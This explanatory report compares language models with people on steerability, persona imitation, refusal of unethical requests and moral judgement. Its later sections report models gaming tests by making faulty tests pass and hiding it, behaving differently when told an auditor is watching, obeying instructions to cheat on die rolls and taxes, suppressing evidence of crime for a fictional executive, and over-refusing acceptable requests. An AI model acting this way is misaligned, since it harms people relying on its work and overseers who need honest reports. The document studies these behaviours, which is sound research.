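If a user asks for a more formal text, the rewrite may be too formal, not formal enough, or suitably formal but twice as long. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure such failures by using formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The formula for reading difficulty, for example, uses sentence length and the number of syllables per word. Together, the four scores give the text's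 position in a four-dimensional space.

Let $\mathbf{z}_0$ be the position of the original text, $\mathbf{z}^*$ the position the user wants, and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the position of the rewrite. The requested change is $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0$ and the achieved change is $\mathbf{a} = \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0$. The steering error is the distance between the text the user wanted and the text the model produced:

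$$\|\mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}}\| = \|\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{a}\|$$

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, as a share of the change the user asked for. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the share of the achieved change that lies at right angles to the request:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{a}) \cdot \mathbf{r}|}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|\mathbf{a}_\perp\|}{\|\mathbf{a}\|}$$

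Here $\mathbf{a}_\perp$ is the part of $\mathbf{a}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. All three measures are zero for a perfect rewrite.

#### An example with two qualities

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. A user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality the same, so the requested change is (0.4, 0). The table compares three hypothetical rewrites.

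| Rewrite | Difficulty, formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Editor's | 0.5, 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | No change to measure |

The model's achieved change is (0.3, 0.3). It falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It also adds 0.3 of unwanted formality to a total movement of 0.42, so its orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and achieved changes, so the angle here is 45 degrees.

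Both the model and the editor would pass a simple test of whether the text had become harder to read. The vector account shows that the model came closer to the requested difficulty, while the editor caused much less change in qualities the user hadn't mentioned. Whether the model matches the editor depends on which of these matters more. Someone preparing a reading test might care most about difficulty, while someone revising a personal letter might care more about keeping its tone.

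#### What Chang and colleagues found

The researchers took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries, and set 32 goals for each. Each goal involved changing three of the four qualities. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model tested, and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. Choosing positions at random would have given 0.770. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but side effects remained common. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model making one attempt, 0.718, which corresponds to a rewrite about 46 degrees away from the requested direction, assuming it moves roughly the right way.

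Many of the side effects followed a pattern. When users asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, the model tended to make the text more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when users wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when they wanted them to change in opposite directions.

Telling a model not to change anything else did not eliminate unwanted changes. Taking the best of several attempts helped more. With four attempts, the small Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than that of any model with one attempt. Human editors also write several drafts, so a fair comparison would give models and people the same number of attempts and the same access to the scoring formulas.

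Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce its steering error, using only reading difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119 and miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294, while orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.121 for the trained model, but the results table lists that figure for the best of 128 attempts by the untrained one.) The untrained model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because the model copied 13% of the texts unchanged and a copy has no side effects.

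These models are now old. The researchers did not test human editors, so a median error of 0.45 could be worse or better than a person's. Editors might also make a text more formal when they make it harder to read, since the two often go together in published writing. They would judge formality by how the text sounds to them, while the formula calculates it from how often each part of speech appears, so a rewrite could score badly even if it pleased every reader.

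### Adopting a persona or viewpoint

Researchers have compared models with people much more often on personas, but the people's role in these studies varies a great deal.

#### People as actors

Jones and Bergen, researchers at UC San Diego, ran Turing tests in which each interrogator chatted with both a person and a model. When the models were prompted to adopt a persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Llama 3.1 405B in 56%, according to the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Without that prompt, interrogators chose the models much less often.

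The interrogators had to choose either the person or the machine as the human, so 50% would have meant parity. They chose the machine 73% of the time, nearly three times as often as they chose the person.

The drop without the prompt shows that the instruction strongly affected the models' behaviour, which is one sign of steerability. But the comparison with people doesn't measure that effect, because the people were not playing a part. The interrogators also did not have to decide whether the model had stuck to its persona, so a model told to play a shy teenager could still win by playing a talkative pensioner.

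*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison with actors, because people and a model imitate the same person. The study began with ten groups of three people who knew each other. In each round, one person chatted by text with the other two for up to ten minutes. One of the two behaved naturally, while the other tried to pass as that person and won $10 for succeeding. The impersonators won 13 of the 30 rounds (43%).

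The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave the model his autobiography, the results of a personality test, a description of his writing style and an archive of about 434,000 messages he had sent or received. His friends and colleagues mistook it for him in 7 of 20 rounds (35%). In ten more rounds, they chose between the model and a friend imitating him, and they chose the model in seven.

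These samples are too small to show whether the model matches human impersonators. The 95% interval for the difference between 35% and 43% runs from about −36 to +19 percentage points, and 7 wins out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. The two sides also had different information and instructions. The model could draw on ten years of messages, while the friends relied on memory. The friends knew they were supposed to deceive someone, but the model's prompt did not mention deception or a game.

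#### The same person two weeks later

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated individuals with the people they represented. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person.

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the simulations gave the same answer as the real person 68.85% of the time. When the people themselves took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives what Park and colleagues call normalised accuracy:

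$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.33. The simulations' score of 0.85 is therefore about 77% of the way from random guessing to the people's own consistency, not 85%. Simulations that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

A model could also score 1 or higher without predicting a person perfectly. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer the other 10%. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always gives their usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 1.10 (0.90/0.82), even though it would never predict the opposite answer.

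The result also depends on the kind of behaviour. In economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, the correlation between simulated and real choices was 0.66, and the interview did not reduce the average error. A later version of the paper, using Claude Opus 5.5, found that no simulation prompted this way predicted people's choices better than assuming everyone makes the average choice. With the interviews alone, the newer model matched 69.4% of the survey answers, almost the same as before. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three points.

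This compares a model's prediction with a person's consistency, and neither measures human acting ability. To measure that, testers would have to give the same transcripts to actors, or perhaps to the participants' spouses, and ask them to fill in the survey as the participants would.

#### Members of a group and outsiders

A model asked to speak as a member of a group can be compared with people in that group or with outsiders imagining how a member would answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made both comparisons in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants and studied 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4,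 answered the same questions after being told which identity to adopt.

The researchers measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity, based on shared words, meaning and a multiple-choice version of each answer. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

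| Identity | "What is it like to be...?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

In one answer about immigration, for example, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision who could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear for every identity, and it did not appear when the task was to rate messages as offensive or rewrite them more positively.

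Wang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training text. Text that names a group is often written by outsiders describing it, while a person with impaired vision who writes about immigration may have no reason to mention their eyesight.

Whether this result counts as parity depends on whom the model is compared with. If its answers resemble those of outsiders imitating a group, the model may have matched ordinary people at imitation. It has still failed if the user wanted to know what members of the group would say. The measure doesn't show whether the model or the outsiders imitated the group better, because that would require measuring how far the outsiders' answers were from the members'.

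The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five multiple-choice options. Making the models' word choices more random did not fix this, and GPT-4 became incoherent before its range of opinions matched people's. A model could match a group's average opinion exactly and still understate how much its members disagree.

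More recent models have improved on some of this. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 got the direction of differences between survey groups right 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, only a few points better than a statistical model based on demographics (76.8%). Models' answers also still vary less than people's. In the later version of the study by Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5's answers were only 70% as spread out as people's when it was given demographic descriptions alone, and 87% when it was given the interviews and other survey answers.

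These studies all ask the model only to adopt a persona. They don't test whether it can play a nurse in under 100 words, become slightly less cheerful when asked, or drop the role when the user wants it to stop. Good results would therefore provide little evidence about the other two kinds of steerability.

### Is matching people the right goal?

Users may want a model to follow formatting instructions more reliably than people do. Suppose a program copies a model's answers into a database and fails whenever an answer contains an extra sentence. If human clerks add an extra sentence in 2% of records, a model that matches them will cause 200 failures in every 10,000 records. The useful standard is the number of failures the database's owner can tolerate.

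Human judgment is more relevant to a request such as "make this slightly more formal", because "slightly" means whatever people use it to mean. If two editors' versions typically differ by 0.15 on the formality scale, a model whose versions differ from theirs by 0.15 is about as close as another editor would be. The request is too vague to require a smaller difference.

The right standard for a persona depends on what the user wants it for. A company may want its customer service assistant to sound like a friendly shop worker without making a shop worker's mistakes. A researcher simulating a survey needs personas that make mistakes, disagree and change their minds as real respondents do.

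Some objections would remain even if a model imitated a group perfectly. Wang and colleagues argue that replacing members of a group with a model stops them from speaking for themselves, a particular concern for groups that others have often spoken for. They consider simulation easier to justify when it supplements people's answers, as in a pilot study. Imitating a particular person raises a different problem. If a model could impersonate someone to their friends as well as another friend could, it would also be useful to a fraudster.

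When an instruction has a harmful aim, users and the public may want a model to comply less than people do. An employee may follow a dishonest instruction because a manager gave it, and a model that did the same would match the employee in a way it shouldn't. Being easy to steer can itself be a risk, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-4's system messages shows.

A test that counts every followed instruction as a success can rank a person above a model that is better at following acceptable instructions. Suppose 10 of 100 instructions are harmful. A person follows 95, including all the harmful ones, while a model follows 88 and refuses all the harmful ones. The person has the higher overall compliance, 95% to 88%. But of the 90 acceptable instructions, the person follows 85 (94%) and the model 88 (98%), so the model is more steerable where steerability is desirable.

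## Refusing unethical requests: how models and people compare

A model can differ from people by helping with requests most people would decline, or by declining requests most people would help with. Refusal benchmarks are meant to count such mistakes, but they rarely include data on how people respond to the same requests.

### How refusal benchmarks work

To build a refusal benchmark, researchers write a list of requests, decide which ones a model should decline, and choose a person or program to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

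Tests of refusal usually use a developer's policy, as with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, or annotators' labels to decide which requests a model should decline. Both are opinions about what should happen, whereas a human baseline would record what people do when given the same requests.

The share of annotators who think a request should be declined can differ greatly from the share of people who would decline it. Suppose 80 out of 100 annotators think a freelance writer should decline to write a student's graded essay. The benchmark would label the request as one to decline, and a model that always declined it would get full marks. But if 100 freelance writers were offered payment to write the essay, perhaps only 30 would decline. The model would agree with most annotators but be much stricter than freelance writers.

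The scoring method can also change the result. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" misses refusals worded differently, and counts a reply that apologises and then helps anyway as a refusal. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, had a similar problem when they studied whether AI agents (language models that can take actions, such as running code) admitted to cheating on programming tasks. A keyword search found an admission in 95 reports, while two language models acting as judges agreed that 259 reports contained at least a partial admission.

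### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A refusal benchmark needs two error rates. If it has $N_H$ harmful requests and the model complies with $C_H$ of them, and $N_A$ acceptable requests of which the model declines $R_A$, then

$$\text{harmful compliance} = \frac{C_H}{N_H} \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \frac{R_A}{N_A}$$

The table shows four hypothetical results on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable requests.

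| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Model that refuses nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Cautious model | 2% | 30% | 84% |
| People | 10% | 5% | 92.5% |

A benchmark that contained only harmful requests would give a perfect score to a useless model that refuses everything. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, therefore includes both unsafe questions and safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

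Real models can have very different scores on the two measures. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4.5 on requests combining text and images, mentioned earlier, amount to about 1% harmful compliance and 69% over-refusal. The cautious model in the table is better than people on harmful compliance but much worse on over-refusal. A claim of parity on refusal therefore needs an equivalence margin for each error rate.

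Which of the two is preferable depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. The cautious model would help with 2 of them and people with 10, but the model would also decline 29,970 acceptable requests, compared with 4,995 for people. That is about 3,100 extra refusals for each harmful reply prevented, which might be worthwhile if the harmful requests were for help with a nerve agent, but not with a white lie.

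### The delegation experiments

The best direct comparison is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), in which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave models and people the same dishonest instructions. They used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on up to 6 cents.

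The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each person wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot, then stated which numbers they expected the agent to report. The researchers classed an instruction as a request for full cheating if its writer expected a six every time. About 14% of the instructions met this definition.

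Another 975 people acted as agents, and each carried out four instructions. They received none of the money from inflated reports, but for one instruction chosen at random, they earned 5 cents for every report that matched what the instruction's writer expected. The ten rolls included two sixes, so an agent who reported honestly when told to cheat fully would earn 10 cents instead of 50 if that instruction was chosen. Each instruction had a one in four chance of being chosen, so honesty cost the agent an average of 10 cents for each such instruction.

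When people and GPT-4 received the same requests for full cheating, people carried out 42% of them and GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. Almost all the human and machine agents followed instructions to be honest, so carelessness alone does not explain why people complied less often with requests to cheat.

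If 14% of instructions ask for full cheating, human agents would comply and cheat fully on about 6% of all jobs, and GPT-4 would on about 13%. Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 would therefore more than double the full cheating that results from these instructions, even if people gave them no more often.

One possible explanation was that people write more bluntly to chatbots than to other people. To check this, Köbis and colleagues also gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, without saying whom they were meant for. GPT-4 still complied with requests meant for people, and many people still refused requests meant for machines.

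#### Other models

The researchers then gave the full-cheating instructions written for machines to four models. Llama 3.3 complied in 79% of cases, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied in 98%.

These percentages are slightly harder to compare with people's because Köbis and colleagues ran each instruction four times and used the median total. A model therefore counted as cheating fully if it did so in at least three of the four runs. If a model complied in 90% of individual runs, about 95% of its medians would count as full cheating. This effect is small compared with the gap between models and people. For comparing GPT-4 with people, 93% is a better figure than 98% because GPT-4 and people received the same mix of instructions in the earlier test.

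#### Tax evasion

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. 695 people wrote instructions for declaring their income, and 869 others acted as agents. Declaring no income counted as full cheating, and declaring only part of it as partial cheating.

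| What the instruction asked for | Agent | Honest | Partial cheating | Full cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | People | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Partial cheating | People | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Partial cheating | GPT-4 | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

GPT-4 was again much more likely than people to carry out a request for full cheating (61% versus 26%), but both declared the full income in 35% of cases. People often compromised by declaring some of the income, while GPT-4 usually declared all or none of it.

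GPT-4 refused as often as people did if refusing means declaring the full income. If cheating less than instructed also counts as refusing, people refused 74% of the time and GPT-4 39%. Such partial cheating still took money from the Red Cross, though less than full cheating would have.

Both people and GPT-4 obeyed requests for full cheating less often in the tax task than in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that models may be more cautious about tax because it is associated with well-known ethical norms. The die-roll task has no obvious victim, so a model could also treat it as a harmless game.

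#### Explicit prohibitions

The researchers also tested whether a short warning would make the models refuse. A general warning said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest said that the model was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. The warnings appeared either in the system message or at the end of the user's instruction.

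In the die-roll task, all six combinations made honesty GPT-4's most common response. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's instruction. This combination was also the most effective in the tax task. The prohibition isn't very practical, because someone who wants a model to cheat has no reason to add it, and a company would need to write a separate one for every kind of dishonesty.

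The prohibitions also make the comparison with people less direct, because the human agents did not receive them. Some who cheated might not have if they had read that misreporting was forbidden.

#### Requests that nobody states

Refusal benchmarks usually contain explicit requests, but people can also get a machine to cheat without asking it to. In two earlier experiments by the same researchers, with 597 and 801 participants, 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. About 75% were honest when they wrote rules telling a machine which number to report for each roll, and about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

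These machines were simple programs that did what the setting implied, so they could not refuse. A language model told to "maximize profit" would have to recognise that the goal might lead to dishonesty. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark of explicit requests and still help with a lot of cheating.

#### How far the results apply

The stakes were tiny. If the agent cheated fully on the die rolls, the writer's payment rose from 35 cents to 60 cents, and an agent who refused lost very little. People might refuse more often if the lie could send them to prison, or less often if their job depended on obeying.

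The agents were American adults recruited online and chosen to resemble the country in age, gender and ethnicity. They represent the general population reasonably well, but not accountants, who must follow professional rules and can lose their licences. Accountants might therefore be stricter than the people in this sample, though some might be more lenient because they have spent years helping clients pay less tax.

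Newer models have also replaced all four that the researchers tested. GPT-4 and its contemporaries were worse than people at refusing these two kinds of dishonesty, but the results don't show whether current models are too.

### Newer models

A brief search found no study that repeated the delegation experiments with models from 2026. The closest test was in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which gave models illegal instructions from a fictional chief executive in a scenario involving evidence of fraud and violent crime. It ran the scenario ten times with each model.

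| Refusals in ten runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 |
| 5 | Grok-4, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 1 | DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 |
| 0 | GPT-4.1, GLM 4.7 |

GPT-5.2 refused and tried every time to warn other employees in the building. GPT-4.1 discussed the evidence of violence in its reasoning and then suppressed it. The models differ so much that no single statement about whether language models refuse illegal requests could be true of all of them.

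The same model can also behave differently from one request to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misreported die rolls in 98% of cases but refused all ten times to help cover up a crime. The difference seems sensible if it reflects how serious the harm is, and people would probably make a similar distinction. But the published results don't include people, so we can't tell from them how many employees would have obeyed the chief executive.

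### Moral judgement

Several studies have compared what models and people say about right and wrong, which is easier to test than what they do. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style, then had it answer 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after the release of the version they used.

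The raters were members of the public, business students and a small panel of scholars and clergy, and they did not know which advice was Appiah's. Some rated individual answers for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and GPT-4 averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher, which would support parity within a margin of half a point. The researchers did not present the comparison as an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

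The other raters saw both answers and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time overall:

| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| Scholars and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the result for the public was statistically significant. With just 11 experts, their true preference for GPT-4 could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. Meincke and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people rated GPT-4o's advice above the Ethicist's and above advice from a representative sample of people. They note that some of the column's dilemmas may have been in GPT-4o's training data, a problem their own choice of dilemmas avoids.

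These ratings measure how useful the advice seemed to readers, which may differ from whether it was right, and style can influence them. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing who had written them. According to Meincke and colleagues, the raters thought GPT-4's reasoning was better. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's writing style. There were only ten pairs of answers, so a few well-written ones could have made a large difference. Meincke and colleagues reduced the effect of style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, though some differences may have remained.

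Models' ratings of behaviour can also follow the same pattern as people's without matching them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations.

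A high correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three actions −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect, but the model's ratings are twice as extreme. The models tested tended to rate bad actions lower than people did, and good and neutral actions higher.

GPT-4o, one of the two, was also among the models that carried out 98% of the requests to cheat on die rolls. A model can therefore judge bad behaviour more strictly than people do and still be more willing than they are to take part in it.

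### Judgement and behaviour

Most tests of moral judgement present a short description and ask for an opinion or a choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions are a poor guide to how a model will act when it has tools and a task. They give four reasons:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the morally important facts, while an agent may have to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
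- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options, while an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent responds to the results of its actions.
- **Internal processing.** The software around an agent can give it a memory and prompt it to make plans, both of which may change what it does.

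They also cite research in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. A questionnaire might predict behaviour quite well for some models or tasks, but that would need testing.

Ozer and Nti gave seven models from 2026 workplace dilemmas in which one option was a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. In half of the dilemmas, they told the model to imagine that it had human impulses. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas.

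The researchers then gave the models small programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. In one task, a program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A model could follow the specification and report the faulty test, or cheat by making the test pass. The table leaves out Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose nearly all the shortcuts in the dilemmas and cheated in 69% and 65% of the programming attempts.

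| Model | Shortcuts in 200 dilemmas | Cheating in 120 programming attempts | Clear explanations when cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | Did not cheat |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | Did not cheat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 83 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 120 | 0 |

The first four models gave identical answers to the dilemmas, but two never cheated and the other two cheated most of the time. Kimi K3 usually told the user what it had done. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly, although it recognised the contradiction every time in its reasoning.

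Some of this may not deserve to be called cheating. The instructions said to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when every test passed, so the agents had to guess which mattered more. When Ozer and Nti added a rule that the specification took priority and that agents should report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. This suggests that much of the cheating came from unclear instructions, though that doesn't excuse an agent that recognised the problem and hid it from the user.

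Nobody had asked these agents to cheat, so the results are not refusal rates, and no people attempted the tasks. Programmers under pressure might also make a faulty test pass without telling anyone. Their questionnaire answers might also be a poor guide to what they would do, so a fair comparison requires observing how both people and models behave.

How often models cheat also depends on the circumstances of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of attempts normally and in 75% when its instructions said that a human auditor would review its changes. With the same notice, Kimi K3's count fell from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, paired agents with a scripted teammate. The agents cheated 62.9% of the time when the teammate was silent, 66.2% when it admitted to cheating, and 55.7% when it said it had reported the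 faulty test. People also behave differently when someone is watching, so anyone claiming that models match people should report whether the models and the people thought they were being watched.

### Why average parity may not be enough

A model that refuses harmful requests as often as people do could still cause more harm, because it may receive far more of them. If it complies with a share $c$ of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in $n$ attempts is

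$$1 - (1-c)^n$$

For a model that refuses 99.9% of the time, $c$ is 0.001. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that it has complied at least once is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

| Refusal rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

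Suppose an employee also refuses 99.9% of the time. A manager who keeps asking for help with fraud may get only five attempts before the employee reports it, which gives a 0.5% chance of success. Someone who can ask the model 1,000 times is much more likely to succeed, even though the refusal rate is the same.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true. If a model always complies with one particular request in a thousand and always refuses the rest, repeating a refused request will never work. The real risk depends on how much a model's answers to the same request vary, and on whether the developer notices repeated attempts and blocks the user. Köbis and colleagues mention as an advantage of machines that delegating to them may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

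Very high refusal rates are also difficult to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no compliance. GPT-5.2 refused the fictional chief executive ten times out of ten, but its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 26%. Even after 240 attempts in which the two Claude models never cheated, the true rate of cheating could be up to about 1.2%.

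For minor wrongs whose harm adds up, the average refusal rate may still be the right measure. If an office handles 10,000 expense claims a year, what matters most is how many false ones get through, so a model that stops as many as a person would is doing as well as the person. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, complying once may be enough to cause the harm, so the standard should be the chance that the model ever complies. A developer could lower that chance by making the model refuse anything that looks similar, but it would also refuse more legitimate questions from chemists and doctors.

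## Conditions for a sound parity claim

A tester can calculate a difference and its confidence interval correctly and still draw a false conclusion if the model and the people did not take the same test in the same way. A fair comparison has to meet six conditions.

| Condition | Likely mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The model and the people answer the same items | One side looks better because its questions were easier |
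| Both have comparable instructions, practice, time and tools | A difference in preparation looks like a difference in ability |
| The people have a reason to try | A model that matches bored people appears to match capable ones |
| Someone checks the answers independently of both sides | Whichever side shares the marker's mistakes scores too high |
| The items are absent from the model's training data | Memory of the answers looks like ability |
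| The task represents the ability named | A narrow skill looks like a broad one |

### The same items in the same format

SuperGLUE's human scores often come from people who answered only a small part of the test set. Humans and models may also answer the same questions in different formats. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, has an easier version in which the test-taker picks one correct option and a harder version that requires finding every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives two OpenAI models' scores on both versions.

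| Model | Pick one correct option | Find all correct options |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

On the harder version, o3 scored 15 points lower and o1 scored 24 points lower, although the questions also differed slightly. People who took the harder version would therefore be at a large disadvantage against a model that took the easier one. Reed and colleagues include a chart of experts' scores next to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro to show how a human baseline helps readers. But on the virology test, the experts took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one, as a note under the chart explains.

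The easier version also made o1 and o3 look equal, perhaps because it could not measure any further improvement. A test with that fault could also make a model look equal to people when it is not.

### Instructions, practice, time and tools

Unequal test conditions can create or hide a difference between a model and people. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains this with a distinction from linguistics between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

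Firestone reviews comparisons between people and image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In three of them, a striking difference shrank or disappeared when researchers changed the conditions:

- Classifiers confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, while people saw only meaningless shapes. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and the people could say anything. When people also had to choose from a few labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.
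- Tiny changes to a picture of a cat could make a classifier call it a dog, although people noticed nothing. Researchers then put a simulated human retina in front of the classifiers. The changes needed to fool them now made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it only briefly.
- As researchers cropped a picture more tightly, people recognised the object until a certain point and then suddenly failed, while classifiers got worse gradually. The crops came from experiments on people. With crops chosen for the classifiers, their accuracy also dropped suddenly.

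The last case shows how easily researchers can treat the human way of doing a task as neutral. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) also warns that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such results.

Some differences between people and models remain under fairer conditions. Nine classifiers did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone considers this difference deep.

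All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and the adjustments made machines and people look more alike. With language models, unequal conditions could favour either side. Testers often put several worked examples in a model's prompt, so people who receive only a one-line instruction have had less practice. But the people in the factuality tests could search the web, while most of the models could not.

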